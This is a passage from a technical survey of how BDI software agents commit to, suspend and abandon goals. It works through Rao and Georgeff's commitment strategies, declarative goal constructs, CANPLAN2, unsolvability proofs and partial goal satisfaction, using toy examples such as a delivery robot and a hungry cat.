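2. Because it preserves its beliefs, it still believes this after its next action, and after the one following that.
3. The belief therefore lasts until the robot believes that it has delivered the parcel, which is the premise that Theorem 1 had to assume.
4. By Theorem 1, the robot will inevitably come to believe that it has delivered the parcel.

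An agent can use this result to work out that it will succeed if it sticks to its intended actions and keeps its beliefs, and that it may fail otherwise. Rao and Georgeff say that this avoids the "Little Nell" problem, which Drew McDermott described in 1982. In that problem, an agent concludes that its intention will succeed, infers that nothing is left to worry about, and drops the intention.

The theorem only partly answers the two criticisms. Rao and Georgeff justify the assumption that an agent keeps its beliefs by considering a world without surprises. A robot that turns a corner and meets a new wall stops believing that it could still deliver its parcel, even though it has made no error. The premises also do not require the intended actions to be related to the goal. A robot that always intends to stay on its charger, and keeps believing that it could still deliver the parcel, satisfies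 both conditions.

In the story by van Zee and colleagues, the owner asks the second version of Bobby for dinner at seven. Bobby knows that the shop closes at five but puts off leaving until the last moment, to keep its schedule free. An open bridge delays it, and it arrives minutes after the shop has closed. Bobby kept its commitment all afternoon by the standards of all three strategies, because none of them specifies when to act. Van Zee and colleagues therefore attach a time to each intended action.

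### What should an unsure agent do?

Rao and Georgeff write that Cohen and Levesque's "fanatical" agent, the one that drops a goal only when it believes the goal achieved or unachievable, corresponds to a single-minded agent with true beliefs. The two are close, but their release conditions are different. Singh translated Cohen and Levesque's condition into branching time, which makes it possible to compare them directly. In Rao and Georgeff's notation:

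- Cohen and Levesque: BEL ¬(optional ◇*p*), so the agent believes that *p* cannot come about.
- Rao and Georgeff: ¬BEL (optional ◇*p*), so the agent does not believe that *p* can come about.

Only the position of "not" has changed. Suppose the robot hears a rumour that builders have bricked up room 12. It now regards two trees as possible, one in which it can deliver the parcel and one in which it cannot.

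| What the robot believes | Cohen and Levesque | Single-minded commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Room 12 is open | Keep the goal | Keep the intention |
| Room 12 may or may not be open | Keep the goal | Drop the intention |
| Nobody will ever get into room 12 | May drop the goal | Drop the intention |

Single-minded commitment alone would only permit the unsure robot to stop, but strong realism requires it to, because an agent can intend only what it believes to be an option. For the same reason, a robot that starts out unsure whether the lift works, and has no other way up, cannot intend to deliver a parcel upstairs.

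Singh's translation also hides the fact that Cohen and Levesque's original condition is the belief that *p* *will* never be true, which is weaker than the belief that it *cannot* be. A robot might be able to deliver the parcel this afternoon but be certain that it will spend the rest of its working life on other errands. Cohen and Levesque allow it to drop the goal, whereas a single-minded robot must keep the intention because delivery is still an option.

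Which condition suits an agent better depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The landing scheduler at Sydney follows Rao and Georgeff's version, which makes sense there because the program loses little by working out a new order when it is unsure whether an aircraft can meet its time. A delivery robot that abandoned every errand on hearing a rumour would be useless. It would do better to keep the goal and go and check. But if it had to be certain that nobody would ever get into room 12, it might never be able to give up the goal, because someone could always knock the wall down. Both conditions are all-or-nothing, and neither depends on how likely success is.

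Later work has moved towards letting an unsure agent keep its goal. By 1995 Rao and Georgeff treated strong realism as one choice among several. Under another, *weak realism*, an agent may pursue anything it does not believe to be inevitably false, so the robot that has heard the rumour may keep its goal. Van Zee and colleagues adopt a similar rule from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, under which an agent that intends an action must not believe that the action's preconditions fail. For example, Bobby can plan to cook dinner for guests assuming that they will come, and drops the plan only after learning that they won't.

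Van Zee and colleagues point out an awkward side effect of this tolerance. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food and later cleaning equipment, but believes it has money for only one. The two intentions are still compatible if Bobby could rob a bank between the two purchases. If that is the only way to carry out both, Bobby's beliefs and intentions may together imply that it will rob the bank. A rule that preserves a commitment as long as there is any way to fulfill it therefore needs some limit on which ways count.

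### The same labels for different rules

Later papers use the names of the strategies inconsistently, even two papers that Lin Padgham co-wrote. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) uses "open minded" for an agent that drops a goal when it becomes impossible. *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) calls the same behaviour "single-minded", which is closer to the 1991 usage.

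Even the 2007 definitions differ from Rao and Georgeff's. Sardina and Padgham's single-minded agent abandons a goal that it deems impossible, which is closer to Cohen and Levesque's condition. Their open-minded agent also drops a goal whose *motivation* is no longer valid, which resembles a relativised goal. Joe could not give up his goal on those grounds, because his motive for going to Mars is as valid as ever. The labels are still used in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026), a review of agent designs that lists blind, single-minded and open-minded agents together with bold and cautious ones. Readers need to check which release condition goes with each label.

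### Firm on means or firm on ends?

An agent can apply one strategy to its ends and another to its means. Rao and Georgeff find an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means particularly interesting. Such an agent can change its ends, but it does not reconsider a means once it has committed to it. This saves the agent from having to choose its means again at every step. In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, also from 1991, Rao and Georgeff describe how an agent with an intended end makes that choice by listing the possible means, choosing the best and committing to it.

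Singh argued in the same year that a rational agent should not be more committed to its means than to its ends, since an end usually has more than one means. He derived this from his budgets of effort, which an agent uses up as it acts. He defined one intention as a means to another if everything the agent does for the first before it next deliberates, it also does for the second.

Suppose the robot gives the delivery a budget of ten units of battery and the route down the east corridor a budget of fifteen. Each metre it drives down the corridor draws on both budgets. After ten units it has nothing left for the delivery, but it can still spend five more on the corridor. Those five would go to the corridor alone, so by Singh's definition the corridor would not have been a means to the delivery. The budget for a means therefore cannot be larger than the budget for its end. Although this result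 depends heavily on the definition, it rules out behaviour that is plainly pointless.

Rao and Georgeff's mixed agent can behave this way. If the recipient cancels the order while the robot is in the corridor, the robot may drop the delivery at once. But it can drop its commitment to the corridor only when it reaches the far end or stops believing that it can. Read literally, the strategy makes the robot continue down the corridor even though it no longer has a delivery to make. Rao and Georgeff may have meant only that the agent does not reconsider its means while it still has the end, and a relativised goal expresses this exactly. If the robot's commitment to the corridor is relative to its intention to make the delivery, it keeps to its route while it has that intention and drops both commitments together.

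The amendment does not help when the agent still wants the end but the means is blocked. Sardina and Padgham describe an agent that wants to quench her thirst and goes to a shop to buy a can of soda. The cans have sold out, but the shop has bottles of water. A single-minded commitment to buying soda could keep her waiting indefinitely, because the shop may restock and so buying soda is still possible. Singh's budget would end the wait if waiting counted against it. Sardina and Padgham instead let the agent drop a blocked plan as soon as she has a workable alternative, so she buys the water. If the shop had nothing else to drink, she would keep her plan and wait, since she would gain nothing by dropping it.

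## Why keep the goal separate from the plan?

An agent can drop a blocked plan and look for another only if it has a record of what the plan was for. In 2002, Winikoff and colleagues pointed out that the main software platforms for building agents kept no such record. In BDI platforms such as PRS and JACK, a goal was an event that triggered a plan, and in the language 3APL, it was just a procedure.

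AgentSpeak, a language that Anand Rao designed in 1996 to capture the essentials of BDI systems, shows the problem on a small scale. Each AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a condition for using it and a body of steps. *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns*, by Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge, gives the example of a robot whose goal is to be at a certain location. Its plan is to go there if its battery is more than 20 per cent full. The program uses the goal only as a label for finding the right plan, even though the goal looks like the description of a state. If the robot's driving routine finishes without an error, the program counts the goal as achieved, even if the robot has stopped in the wrong place.

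A goal of this kind is *procedural*, and the agent fulfils it by carrying out the actions. An agent fulfils a *declarative* goal only when it believes the desired state holds, however that came about. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* calls the two kinds "goals-to-do" and "goals-to-be".

The early platforms used procedures for good reasons. Looking up a ready-made plan is quick, which matters when the surroundings change faster than an agent can deliberate. If a goal comes with plans, the agent also has some means of pursuing it, unlike a goal to make it stop raining.

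An agent that stores only a procedure cannot check whether it has reached its goal, whether the goal has become impossible, or whether one goal interferes with another. It also cannot follow any of Rao and Georgeff's commitment strategies, because it has no description of the desired state to compare with its beliefs. Logicians could not use their theories to verify real programs, because a goal was a state in the theory but a series of actions in the program.

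### Five requirements

Winikoff and colleagues wanted to keep the ready-made plans and add a description of the state those plans are meant to achieve. They compared Rao and Georgeff's theory with two others to decide how such a goal should behave, and arrived at five properties.

| Property | What it requires | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | The agent drops a goal only when it succeeds or has a good reason to stop | Crates in one corridor do not end the delivery |
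| Unachieved | The agent drops a goal as soon as the desired state holds | The robot stops if a porter has delivered the parcel |
| Possible | The agent drops a goal as failed when a stated condition becomes true | The robot stops if it believes that builders have bricked up room 12 |
| Consistent | The agent does not pursue conflicting goals at the same time | The robot does not try to visit two rooms at once |
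| Known | The agent has a record of its own goals | The robot can list its errands |

The designer supplies a *failure condition*, and the agent treats its goal as possible until it notices that this condition is true. The agent doesn't have to work out for itself whether it can still succeed.

Researchers disagreed about whether an agent's goals must be consistent with each other. The language GOAL requires only that each goal be possible to satisfy on its own, so an agent may have one goal of being at home and another of being at the movies, which it can achieve at different times. Winikoff and colleagues object only to pursuing conflicting goals at the same time, so the two positions are closer than they look.

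To detect a conflict between its goals, an agent has to know what they are and what they will require. Winikoff and colleagues imagine an agent with 50 units of energy. One of its goals needs 20 units, and another has two subgoals that need 25 each. If the agent compares the first goal with each subgoal separately, it finds no problem, because 20 and 25 make 45. But the first goal and both subgoals together need 70. An agent that only ran its procedures would not detect the conflict until it ran out of energy.

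### How the goal construct works

Winikoff and colleagues combined the state and the plans in a single programming construct, Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*), which means "achieve *s* using the plans *P*, failing if *f* becomes true". The success condition *s* and the failure condition *f* are statements that the agent tests against its beliefs, and they must never both be true. Each plan in *P* has a condition that must hold before the agent may use it.

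The agent pursues the goal as follows:

1. If *s* or *f* is already true, it does nothing.
2. Otherwise it starts a plan whose condition holds, and watches for *s* and *f* while carrying it out.
3. If *s* or *f* becomes true along the way, it aborts the plan.
4. If it has finished with *P* and neither is true, it goes back to step 1 in the new situation.

The goal succeeds if the agent stops with *s* true and fails if it stops with *f* true. If a plan fails, the agent tries any other usable plans in *P* and returns to step 1 when none are left.

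Formally, let *S* be the situation at the start. Let run(*P*, *S*) be the sequence of situations that results from carrying out *P*, cut off as soon as *s* or *f* is true. The sequence that results from pursuing the goal *G* is then:

- exec(*G*, *S*) = *S* alone, if *s* or *f* holds in *S*
- exec(*G*, *S*) = run(*P*, *S*), if that run ends with *s* or *f* true, or never ends
- exec(*G*, *S*) = run(*P*, *S*) followed by exec(*G*, *S*′), otherwise, where *S*′ is the last situation in the run

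None of these lines refers to whether the plan succeeded. If *s* and *f* are both still false when a plan ends, the agent starts again, whether the plan ran perfectly or broke down. In their 2008 framework, van Riemsdijk and colleagues call this the "decoupling" of plan execution from goal achievement and credit it to the 2002 paper.

The construct also works for goals inside other goals. While an agent pursues a subgoal, it keeps checking whether the larger goal has succeeded or failed. If either has happened, the agent abandons the subgoal and its plan as well.

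### The hungry cat

Winikoff and colleagues illustrate the construct with a cat that is on the floor and knows there is food on the table. The success condition *s* is that the cat is in the same place as some food, and the failure condition *f* is that there is no food. The cat's plan is to look around the room, work out a route to the food and follow it. It decides to jump onto a chair and from there onto the table.

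The cat reaches the chair, but a human then moves the chair too far from the table for the second jump, so the plan fails. The cat still isn't at any food, but food is still available, so *s* and *f* are both false and the cat keeps its goal. It looks around again and finds a new route, from the chair to a shelf and then down to the table.

When the cat lands on the shelf, it finds food there. Now *s* is true, so the cat drops the rest of its plan and eats on the shelf. A cat with a purely procedural goal would have walked past the food and jumped down to the table, because its instructions were to follow the route to the end.

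In another version of the story, the human leaves the chair alone and takes the food off the table. The cat makes both jumps and completes its plan, but the table is empty. With a procedural goal, the cat would count this as success and go on to the next step of its program, eating. With the goal construct, *s* is still false, so the cat looks around again for other food.

Finally, the human might clear away all the food in the room. As soon as the cat believes there is none, *f* is true and the cat gives up, even if it is halfway along a route that is still open. The goal fails here even though nothing is wrong with the plan.

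The last case depends on how the designer expresses *f*. The cat's initial beliefs cover which jumps it can make but do not mention food. If "there is no food" means that the cat has no belief about any food, as it would in the programming language Prolog, then *f* is true from the start and the cat gives up before looking around. In the worked example the cat does look around, so *f* must mean that the cat believes there is no food. But then the cat can never give up in the sample program, because it records where food is and has no way of recording that there is none. The position of "not" matters here, as it did in the release conditions of Cohen and Levesque and of Rao and Georgeff.

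### When does the agent stop?

Winikoff and colleagues' Proposition 1 proves that, under this construct, every situation in which neither *s* nor *f* holds has a successor, and any situation in which either holds is the last. The agent therefore stops pursuing the goal if and only if *s* or *f* becomes true. This is true for any set of plans, however bad.

The proposition does not guarantee that the agent ever stops. Cohen and Levesque assumed that no agent persists forever, and Rao and Georgeff had a similar axiom, but the goal construct includes no such assumption. If *s* and *f* both stay false, the agent may carry out a single plan that never ends or work through its plans again and again.

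The cat's program contains a loop of this kind. Reaching food is one step in a plan for the larger goal of no longer being hungry. The failure condition of that larger goal can never be true. If the cat gives up on reaching food, the plan fails, so the cat starts the plan again and gives up again until food appears. Sardina and Padgham later used a language called CANPLAN2 to address plans that keep failing.

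A designer may also want an agent to pursue a goal endlessly. Hübner and colleagues describe a robot that patrols a museum at night. They deliberately made its goal unachievable, so that nothing the robot does or perceives will lead it to believe it has finished. It wanders until dawn, then stops because its reason for patrolling was that it was night.

For most goals, however, the only protection against endless retrying is a well-chosen failure condition, *f*. A good failure condition makes success impossible and stays true once it becomes true. *Dynamics of Declarative Goals in Agent Programming* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of an agent that wants an egg sunny side up and learns that someone has scrambled it. The agent does not have to work out that its goal is now impossible, because its designer knew that eggs cannot be unscrambled and wrote a rule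 that treats a scrambled egg as failure.

Alternatively, the agent could determine for itself that success is impossible. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues consider this very hard in general, because the agent would have to show that no possible future contains its goal state. They suggest checking only a limited number of steps ahead, or only the futures that the agent's own plans could produce. Either shortcut could make an agent give up too early. The delivery robot might have no plan for getting through a locked door and conclude that delivery is impossible, even though someone will unlock the door in ten minutes.

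The choice of *f* also determines how committed the agent is. The agent is blindly committed if *f* can never be true, and close to single-minded if *f* is a sign that the goal has become impossible.

### Other ways to store a goal

GOAL had the opposite shortcoming to AgentSpeak. A GOAL agent stores its goals as states, in a database separate from its beliefs. But its program consists of rules that each pair a condition with one action, such as "if you want the parcel in room 12 and believe that the corridor is clear, drive forward". Winikoff and colleagues object that the agent cannot follow a plan consisting of a sequence of steps.

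The 2005 approach of van Riemsdijk and colleagues also keeps goals in a separate database, the *goal base*. When a plan fails, the goal stays there, and the agent can choose another plan or wait for conditions to improve. An agent using the goal construct can't wait, because it starts again when it runs out of plans.

An agent with a goal base can drop a goal by deleting it once the agent believes it has achieved the goal. It can also keep the goal in the database but ignore it for as long as it believes the goal is true. These approaches differ if the goal later becomes false. If someone carries the parcel out of room 12 after the robot has delivered it, a robot that deleted its goal does nothing, while one that ignored it sets out to deliver the parcel again. Ignoring the goal therefore turns an achievement goal into something like a maintenance goal, which may or may not suit the application.

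The same choice arises for failure rules. If a rule suppresses a goal only while its condition holds, the goal returns when the condition ends. This matters when the condition is that a door is locked, since the door may later be unlocked. It makes no difference when an egg has been scrambled, because that can't be undone.

An agent with a stored goal can also work out intermediate goals. An agent in Utrecht that wants to be in New York may have a plan for getting to Schiphol airport and another for flying from Schiphol to New York, but none for the whole journey. If its goals were only labels for plans, it would be stuck in Utrecht, because its only plan for reaching New York starts at Schiphol. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose rules that let the agent adopt "be at Schiphol" as a goal because it wants to be in New York and has a plan for getting there from Schiphol.

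Hübner and colleagues argue that none of this requires a new language. They work in Jason, an extended version of AgentSpeak, and turn a procedural goal into a declarative one by adding a test to the end of each plan. After driving to its destination, the robot checks whether it believes it is there, and if it doesn't, the plan fails. Two more plans complete the basic pattern. One does nothing if the agent has already reached the goal state, and the other ends the goal early if the agent comes to believe partway through that it has reached that state.

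In the basic pattern, the agent gives up after one failed plan. Other patterns make it more persistent:

- The backtracking pattern makes the agent try again after a failure. It may choose the same plan each time and loop, so the programmer has to write the conditions of the plans carefully.
- The exclusive pattern prevents the agent from using any plan twice. This removes the loop, but the agent may run out of plans and drop the goal unachieved.
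- The blind-commitment pattern keeps the agent pursuing the goal even when it has no plan that it can use.

Other patterns add a failure condition, a reason for having the goal, or both. In one example, a robot goes to the fridge because its owner wants a beer. It may stop if it learns that there is no beer there or that its owner no longer wants one. The programmer writes one plan for getting to the fridge, and a preprocessor expands it into six.

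Oddly, under these patterns, the robot's goal of going to the fridge ends in failure if it learns that there is no beer, but in *success* if the owner changes their mind. In Jason, an agent whose subgoal has succeeded carries on with the next step of the larger plan. If that step were to take a beer out of the fridge, the robot would attempt it from wherever it was standing. The programmer can prevent this by making the owner's change of mind a reason to drop the larger goal too, but the pattern doesn't do so automatically.

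| Approach | Where the goal is | If the plan ends without reaching the state | If the plan fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AgentSpeak | In the label that triggers the plan | The agent counts the goal as achieved | Rao provided an event for dropping the goal but did not explain its meaning |
| Goal(*s*, *P*, *f*) | In *s*, next to the plans | The agent starts again | The agent tries its other plans, then starts again |
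| Goal base | In a separate database | The goal remains, and the agent may choose another plan or wait | The same |
| Jason with patterns | In a test at the end of each plan | The test fails, and so does the plan | The agent gives up or tries again, depending on the pattern |

Patterns are the easiest approach to adopt, and programmers can modify them. But Jason itself still doesn't distinguish a declarative goal from any other label, so patterns do less to help an agent compare its goals and find conflicts. To stop the museum robot from heading for two pieces of rubbish at once, Hübner and colleagues had to write a separate pattern that makes it adopt one cleaning goal at a time.

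### What does the separation cost?

An agent that stops as soon as it reaches its goal has to keep checking whether it has. Bordini, Collier and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, add a goal condition to every plan and have the agent test every condition in each reasoning cycle. An agent with ten intentions, each containing five nested goals, would make up to fifty tests before every action. The agent starts with the outermost goal of each intention, because dropping it also removes everything beneath it. Bordini and colleagues accept "some computational burden" in return for avoiding unnecessary actions.

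They built their design into Jason and into a similar language, ASTRA, and both extended versions ran faster than the originals. In the test, one agent invited eleven others to bid for a task, collected their answers and awarded a contract. The original Jason agent wasted time considering early replies while it was still sending invitations. The extended version's agent considered replies only while it had the goal of collecting bids.

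This result is weak evidence about how much work monitoring takes. The speed-up came from tying the agent's reactions to its goals, and Bordini and colleagues acknowledge that it may be specific to this application. In the Jason program, they also set the condition for the bidding goal to "false" and used a separate command to end the goal, so the test for it was trivial. A goal such as "every parcel on the third floor is in the right room" would take more work to check.

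Designers can reduce how often the agent tests for success. The 2008 framework of van Riemsdijk and colleagues includes a version of the achievement goal that the agent checks only between plans, although this version sends a robot to room 12 with an empty tray. The patterns of Hübner and colleagues use the event that Jason already produces whenever a belief changes, so the agent does not have to test for success at every step. But Jason handles one event per cycle, so an agent with a backlog may take several needless actions before it reaches the event that makes it stop.

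Retrying also takes effort. The museum robot has to stop cleaning while it recharges. Hübner and colleagues could have made a charged battery a condition of every cleaning plan, but the robot would then have kept attempting the goal with no usable plan. Instead, they suspend the goal until the battery is full.

The remaining problem is that the agent tests *s* and *f* against its beliefs, which more computing power does not solve. Winikoff and colleagues prove that their programming rules implement the construct correctly, but only if the agent believes each condition it tests exactly when that condition is true. The cat's program updates its belief about the cat's location as soon as the cat jumps. If the human takes the food while the cat is in the air, the cat may land still believing that there is food on the table. Its beliefs then satisfy *s*, so the goal ends in success even though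 the table is empty. To avoid this, the cat would have to look at the table again before testing *s*.

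## What happens when plans keep failing?

Separating the goal from the plan lets an agent try again after a failure, but the agent needs a way to tell when another attempt is pointless. This is hardest with subgoals, which matter only because they serve a larger goal. Sardina and Padgham designed the language CANPLAN2 partly to handle subgoals, and they used the thirsty shopper example to show what was wrong with earlier languages.

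Suppose the shopper has two plans for quenching her thirst, one for soda and one for water. She has chosen soda and has the subgoal of buying a can, but the cans have sold out.

An AgentSpeak agent can drop a whole intention as soon as it cannot take the next step. For example, an agent that plans to quench its thirst with soda might give up on quenching its thirst because there is no soda. In CAN, the language built around the goal construct of Winikoff and colleagues, an agent keeps a subgoal until the subgoal succeeds or its failure condition becomes true, so a thirsty agent could wait for soda indefinitely. CANPLAN2 has rules that make the agent switch to water.

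### When to drop a blocked plan

A plan is *blocked* if the agent cannot take its next step, for instance because there is no can on the shelf. Sardina and Padgham write *P*₁ ▷ *P*₂ for an agent that is carrying out *P*₁ and holding *P*₂ in reserve. In CANPLAN2, the agent drops *P*₁ only if *P*₁ is blocked and it can act on *P*₂ now. If it can't act on *P*₂, it keeps *P*₁ and waits. In CANPLAN, the earlier version, the agent drops the blocked plan first and may then find that it can't act on *P*₂ either.

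They also changed the rule for restarting a goal. A CAN or CANPLAN agent with a blocked plan could always start the subgoal again from the beginning, so the subgoal itself never counted as blocked. In CANPLAN2, the agent restarts a subgoal only if this gives it something to do. At the shop, the new rules work as follows:

1. There is no can to buy, so the shopper's plan for getting soda is blocked.
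2. She checks her other plans for getting soda. She cannot act on any of them, so the whole subgoal is blocked.
3. The soda plan for quenching her thirst depends on that subgoal, so it is blocked too.
4. She can act on her other plan for quenching her thirst, so she switches to water. The subgoal of buying soda disappears along with the plan that needed it.

Sardina and Padgham call this commitment "flexible single-minded". They prove that a CANPLAN2 agent drops a declarative goal only if it has achieved the goal, the goal's failure condition is true, or a higher goal no longer needs it. The last case includes the shopper's switch to water and situations where the higher goal has already succeeded or failed.

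Another of their theorems shows that the agent reconsiders a higher goal only after it has run out of options for the goals below it. This preserves as much of the work already done as possible, but it can be wasteful because the agent doesn't weigh how much time or effort each option takes. If the shopper also has a plan for buying soda at a shop across town, she will walk there before she considers the water in front of her.

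The rule also helps only when a plan gets stuck. Suppose the shopper has a plan for using a vending machine, and the machine returns her coins every time without giving her a can. She can always carry out this plan, so she is never blocked and may keep inserting coins. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge this problem, and assume that when an agent can use a plan, it has good reason to expect the plan to work.

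The rule also doesn't help with a blocked goal that has no higher-level goal, because the agent can drop such a goal only after achieving it or when a failure condition becomes true.

### Why failure conditions are not enough

A designer can try to prevent endless waiting by adding more cases to the failure condition. The delivery robot might give up if builders have bricked up room 12, the lift has broken down or the recipient has moved to another city. But the designer can list only the obstacles they think of, and the robot can test only for those it can represent and detect. If the parcel contains ice cream that has melted, nobody can deliver what the recipient ordered, but every condition on the list may still be false.

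A more general condition would be that the goal is impossible, whatever the reason. In Khan and Lespérance's *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (2010), an agent knows that a goal is impossible if the goal is false on every path that starts from a situation the agent thinks it might be in. A path is an endless sequence of situations, each of which the agent can reach from the one before. This definition covers the melted ice cream and every other obstacle, but it doesn't give the agent a practical way to check all those paths.

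Many agent programs treat a goal as failed once they run out of plans, which can make them give up too early. CANPLAN2 agents can also look ahead through combinations of their plans before acting, and they drop a planning goal if they find no solution. But they can still search only the plans that somebody put in their library.

Looking ahead can also help the agent avoid failures that it can't recover from. de Silva (2017), in *BDI Agent Reasoning with Guidance from HTN Recipes*, recommends it when irreversible actions could lead to a dead end, or when actions use up important resources. If the vending machine kept the shopper's last coin, she could no longer buy water, even with a second plan.

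### Proving that no plan exists

Researchers in automated planning have developed programs that try to prove a task unsolvable. A planning task consists of a starting state, a set of possible actions and a goal. In the 2016 *Unsolvability International Planning Competition*, each program had 30 minutes to answer "solvable", "unsolvable" or "unknown", and it scored points only for correctly identifying unsolvable tasks. To discourage programs from answering "unsolvable" just because they could not find a plan, the organisers included some hard but solvable tasks and disqualified a program from a whole group of tasks if it called one of these unsolvable. All three variants of one entrant, *Fast Downward Aidos* (2020), proved more tasks unsolvable than any rival.

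Suppose the delivery robot is on the ground floor with a parcel for a room upstairs. The lift is broken, and the robot can neither repair it nor climb stairs. Let *S* be the set of all states in which the robot and the parcel are on the ground floor and the lift is broken. Every action the robot can take in *S* leads to a state in *S*, where the parcel is still on the ground floor, so the robot cannot deliver it, however many actions it takes. This argument is short even if *S* contains millions of states.

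Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, turned this kind of reasoning into proofs that a computer can check. They call a state *dead* if no successful plan passes through it. One of their rules, slightly simplified, is:

If every action from *S* leads either to *S* or to a dead state, and *S* contains no goal state, then every state in *S* is dead.

If the starting state is dead, the task is unsolvable. A separate program can check a proof that the state is dead in time that grows only polynomially with the proof's length. Finding the proof is harder, because deciding whether a state is dead is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

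Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) explain in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* that anyone can check a plan by going through its steps, but a proof that no plan exists may be exponentially longer than the description of the task. They built a system that certifies unsolvability for tasks in which actions take time and can overlap. For systems that combine discrete steps with continuous change, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that whether a plan exists is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer the question in every case.

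Even a correct proof applies only to the planner's model of the world. The proof about the broken lift assumes that only the robot's actions change anything. If a mechanic repairs the lift in an hour, the delivery becomes possible. An agent that can rely on its model may drop a goal it has proved unreachable, but in a building full of people it might do better to wait.

An agent may also have reason to stop without a proof that its goal is impossible. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (2025) describes certificates proving that no plan for a task costs less than a given amount. If a delivery is worth 100 units and a certificate shows that every plan costs at least 100, the robot has nothing to gain by attempting it.

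Most of the time, an agent whose plans have failed will have neither a new plan nor a proof that none exists. This is the competition's "unknown", and an agent program needs something to do in that case besides retrying and dropping the goal. (Language-model agents rarely give up correctly: those in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) recognised an unsolvable task in only 8.9 per cent of episodes.)

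### Suspending a goal and resuming it

CANPLAN2 agents can wait, but they cannot formally suspend a goal. Suspension takes more than a pause, because a half-finished plan may have left other people expecting something. *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) therefore distinguishes *dropping* a goal, which only means stopping work on it, from *aborting* it, which may also include cleaning up. Suspending and resuming a goal can each require extra steps too.

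Their example is a software assistant that helps an employee called Alice submit a conference paper. The assistant has got a paper number from her company and asked her manager for clearance to publish. Alice then has to put the paper aside for more urgent work. The company gives clearance only to papers in progress, so the assistant must withdraw its request when it suspends the goal and send a new one when it resumes. If Alice later finds that she cannot attend the conference, the assistant aborts the goal and cancels both the request and the paper number.

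The assistant can also abort a plan but keep the goal. Suppose Alice is waiting for clearance when a promotion gives her the right to publish without asking. The assistant withdraws the request to her manager but keeps the goal of obtaining clearance, which it now achieves by registering a form.

An agent can suspend a goal and attach a condition for resuming it, such as the lift working again. Harland and colleagues do not let the agent resume automatically when the condition becomes true, because other things may have changed. If the travel budget has run out while the paper was on hold, the assistant should abort the goal. The agent therefore has to remember what the goal was for. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* likewise says that systems built on language models should record why a commitment is active and what may suspend or end it.

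Harland and colleagues describe what an agent should do once it has decided to suspend or abort a goal, but not when it should decide to. Khan and Lespérance give one answer, based on priorities. Their agent keeps all its goals in a ranked list and works down from the top, making each goal active if it is possible and compatible with the active goals above it. Otherwise the goal stays on the list but becomes inactive. The agent repeats this whenever the world changes.

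In one example, an agent wants to be rich always, to get a PhD eventually and to be happy always, in that order of priority. She knows that a PhD is incompatible with being rich and with being happy, so she pursues wealth and happiness and leaves the PhD inactive. Suppose she then learns that she can't always be rich. The procedure makes the PhD active, and happiness becomes inactive because it ranks below the PhD. An agent like this never permanently loses a goal because of a temporary obstacle. But its commitments are weak, because it abandons an active goal whenever a conflicting goal higher on the list becomes possible.

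### Settling for part of a goal

Some goals are worth achieving in part. *Towards Reasoning with Partial Goal Satisfaction in Intelligent Agents* (van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith, 2012) gives the example of a leak at a chemical plant. An emergency team has to block the roads, evacuate two houses and search a forest for people. The search goes slowly, and the team realises it can't finish before dark. An agent that treated the search as all-or-nothing might abandon it, even though finding only some of the people would still get them out of danger.

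In their framework, each goal has a scale of progress and a *completion value*, the point on the scale at which the goal counts as achieved. The agent uses two functions:

- φ(*s*) is the progress it has made in the present situation *s*.
- φ̂(*s*, *m*) is an upper limit on the progress it could still reach from *s* using means *m*, such as a certain plan or number of people.

If the upper limit is below the completion value, the agent cannot fully achieve the goal with those means. Suppose the forest has three tracks and the team can search at most two of them by nightfall. The upper limit is two and the completion value is three, so the team should find other means, ask for help or change the goal to searching two tracks.

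Lowering the goal is not always acceptable. In the same scenario, the team is short of people and the commander proposes leaving one of the three roads open. Headquarters refuses, because people could then enter the area and need to be evacuated, and sends another team to block the road. Searching two-thirds of the forest still achieves much of the search's purpose, but a roadblock may not achieve much of its purpose if people can get in by the remaining road.

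When an agent has several goals that it cannot achieve together, a planner can work out which ones to give up. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), a user whose goals conflict can ask how to make the task solvable. The system answers with sets of goals, and giving up all the goals in any one set would make the task solvable. The user then decides which goals matter least.

Both functions in van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith's framework may be estimates. If the agent overestimates what it can still reach, or underestimates what it has already done, it will go on for too long. The opposite errors make it stop too soon.

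### Effort is not progress

Harland and colleagues proposed two ways to measure progress in their 2022 paper on the Mars rover. The first compares the resources the agent has used, such as energy and time, with the amount it expects to need. The second counts how many of the intended effects the agent has brought about. They prefer resources to a count of actions, because driving to a canyon and switching on a light would each count as one action.

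The rover's task for the day has four intended effects: measuring a nearby rock, reaching a canyon, listing the targets there and measuring one of them. Suppose it tries to measure the rock with its drill, then with its thermal camera, and both attempts fail. It has used time, memory and part of the drill's limited life without achieving any of the four effects. Its progress measured by resources used is now well ahead of its progress measured by effects achieved. If this gap keeps widening, that is a sign that the rover's plans are failing, even if none of them is blocked.

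Harland and colleagues intend these measures to help an agent decide whether to continue, suspend or abort a goal. For example, an agent with two conflicting goals might continue with the one that is closer to completion. But the agent can't tell from either measure whether it can finish. A rover that has achieved three of the four effects may be unable to achieve the last one, and it can't recover the resources it has already used, whatever it decides. To choose sensibly, it also needs to know how likely another attempt is to succeed, what resources that attempt would use and how much success is worth.

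### How many failures are enough?

Suppose a delivery is worth 100 units and each attempt uses up 5. The robot initially assigns a 0.9 probability to the delivery being possible. If it is possible, each attempt independently has a 0.3 chance of succeeding.

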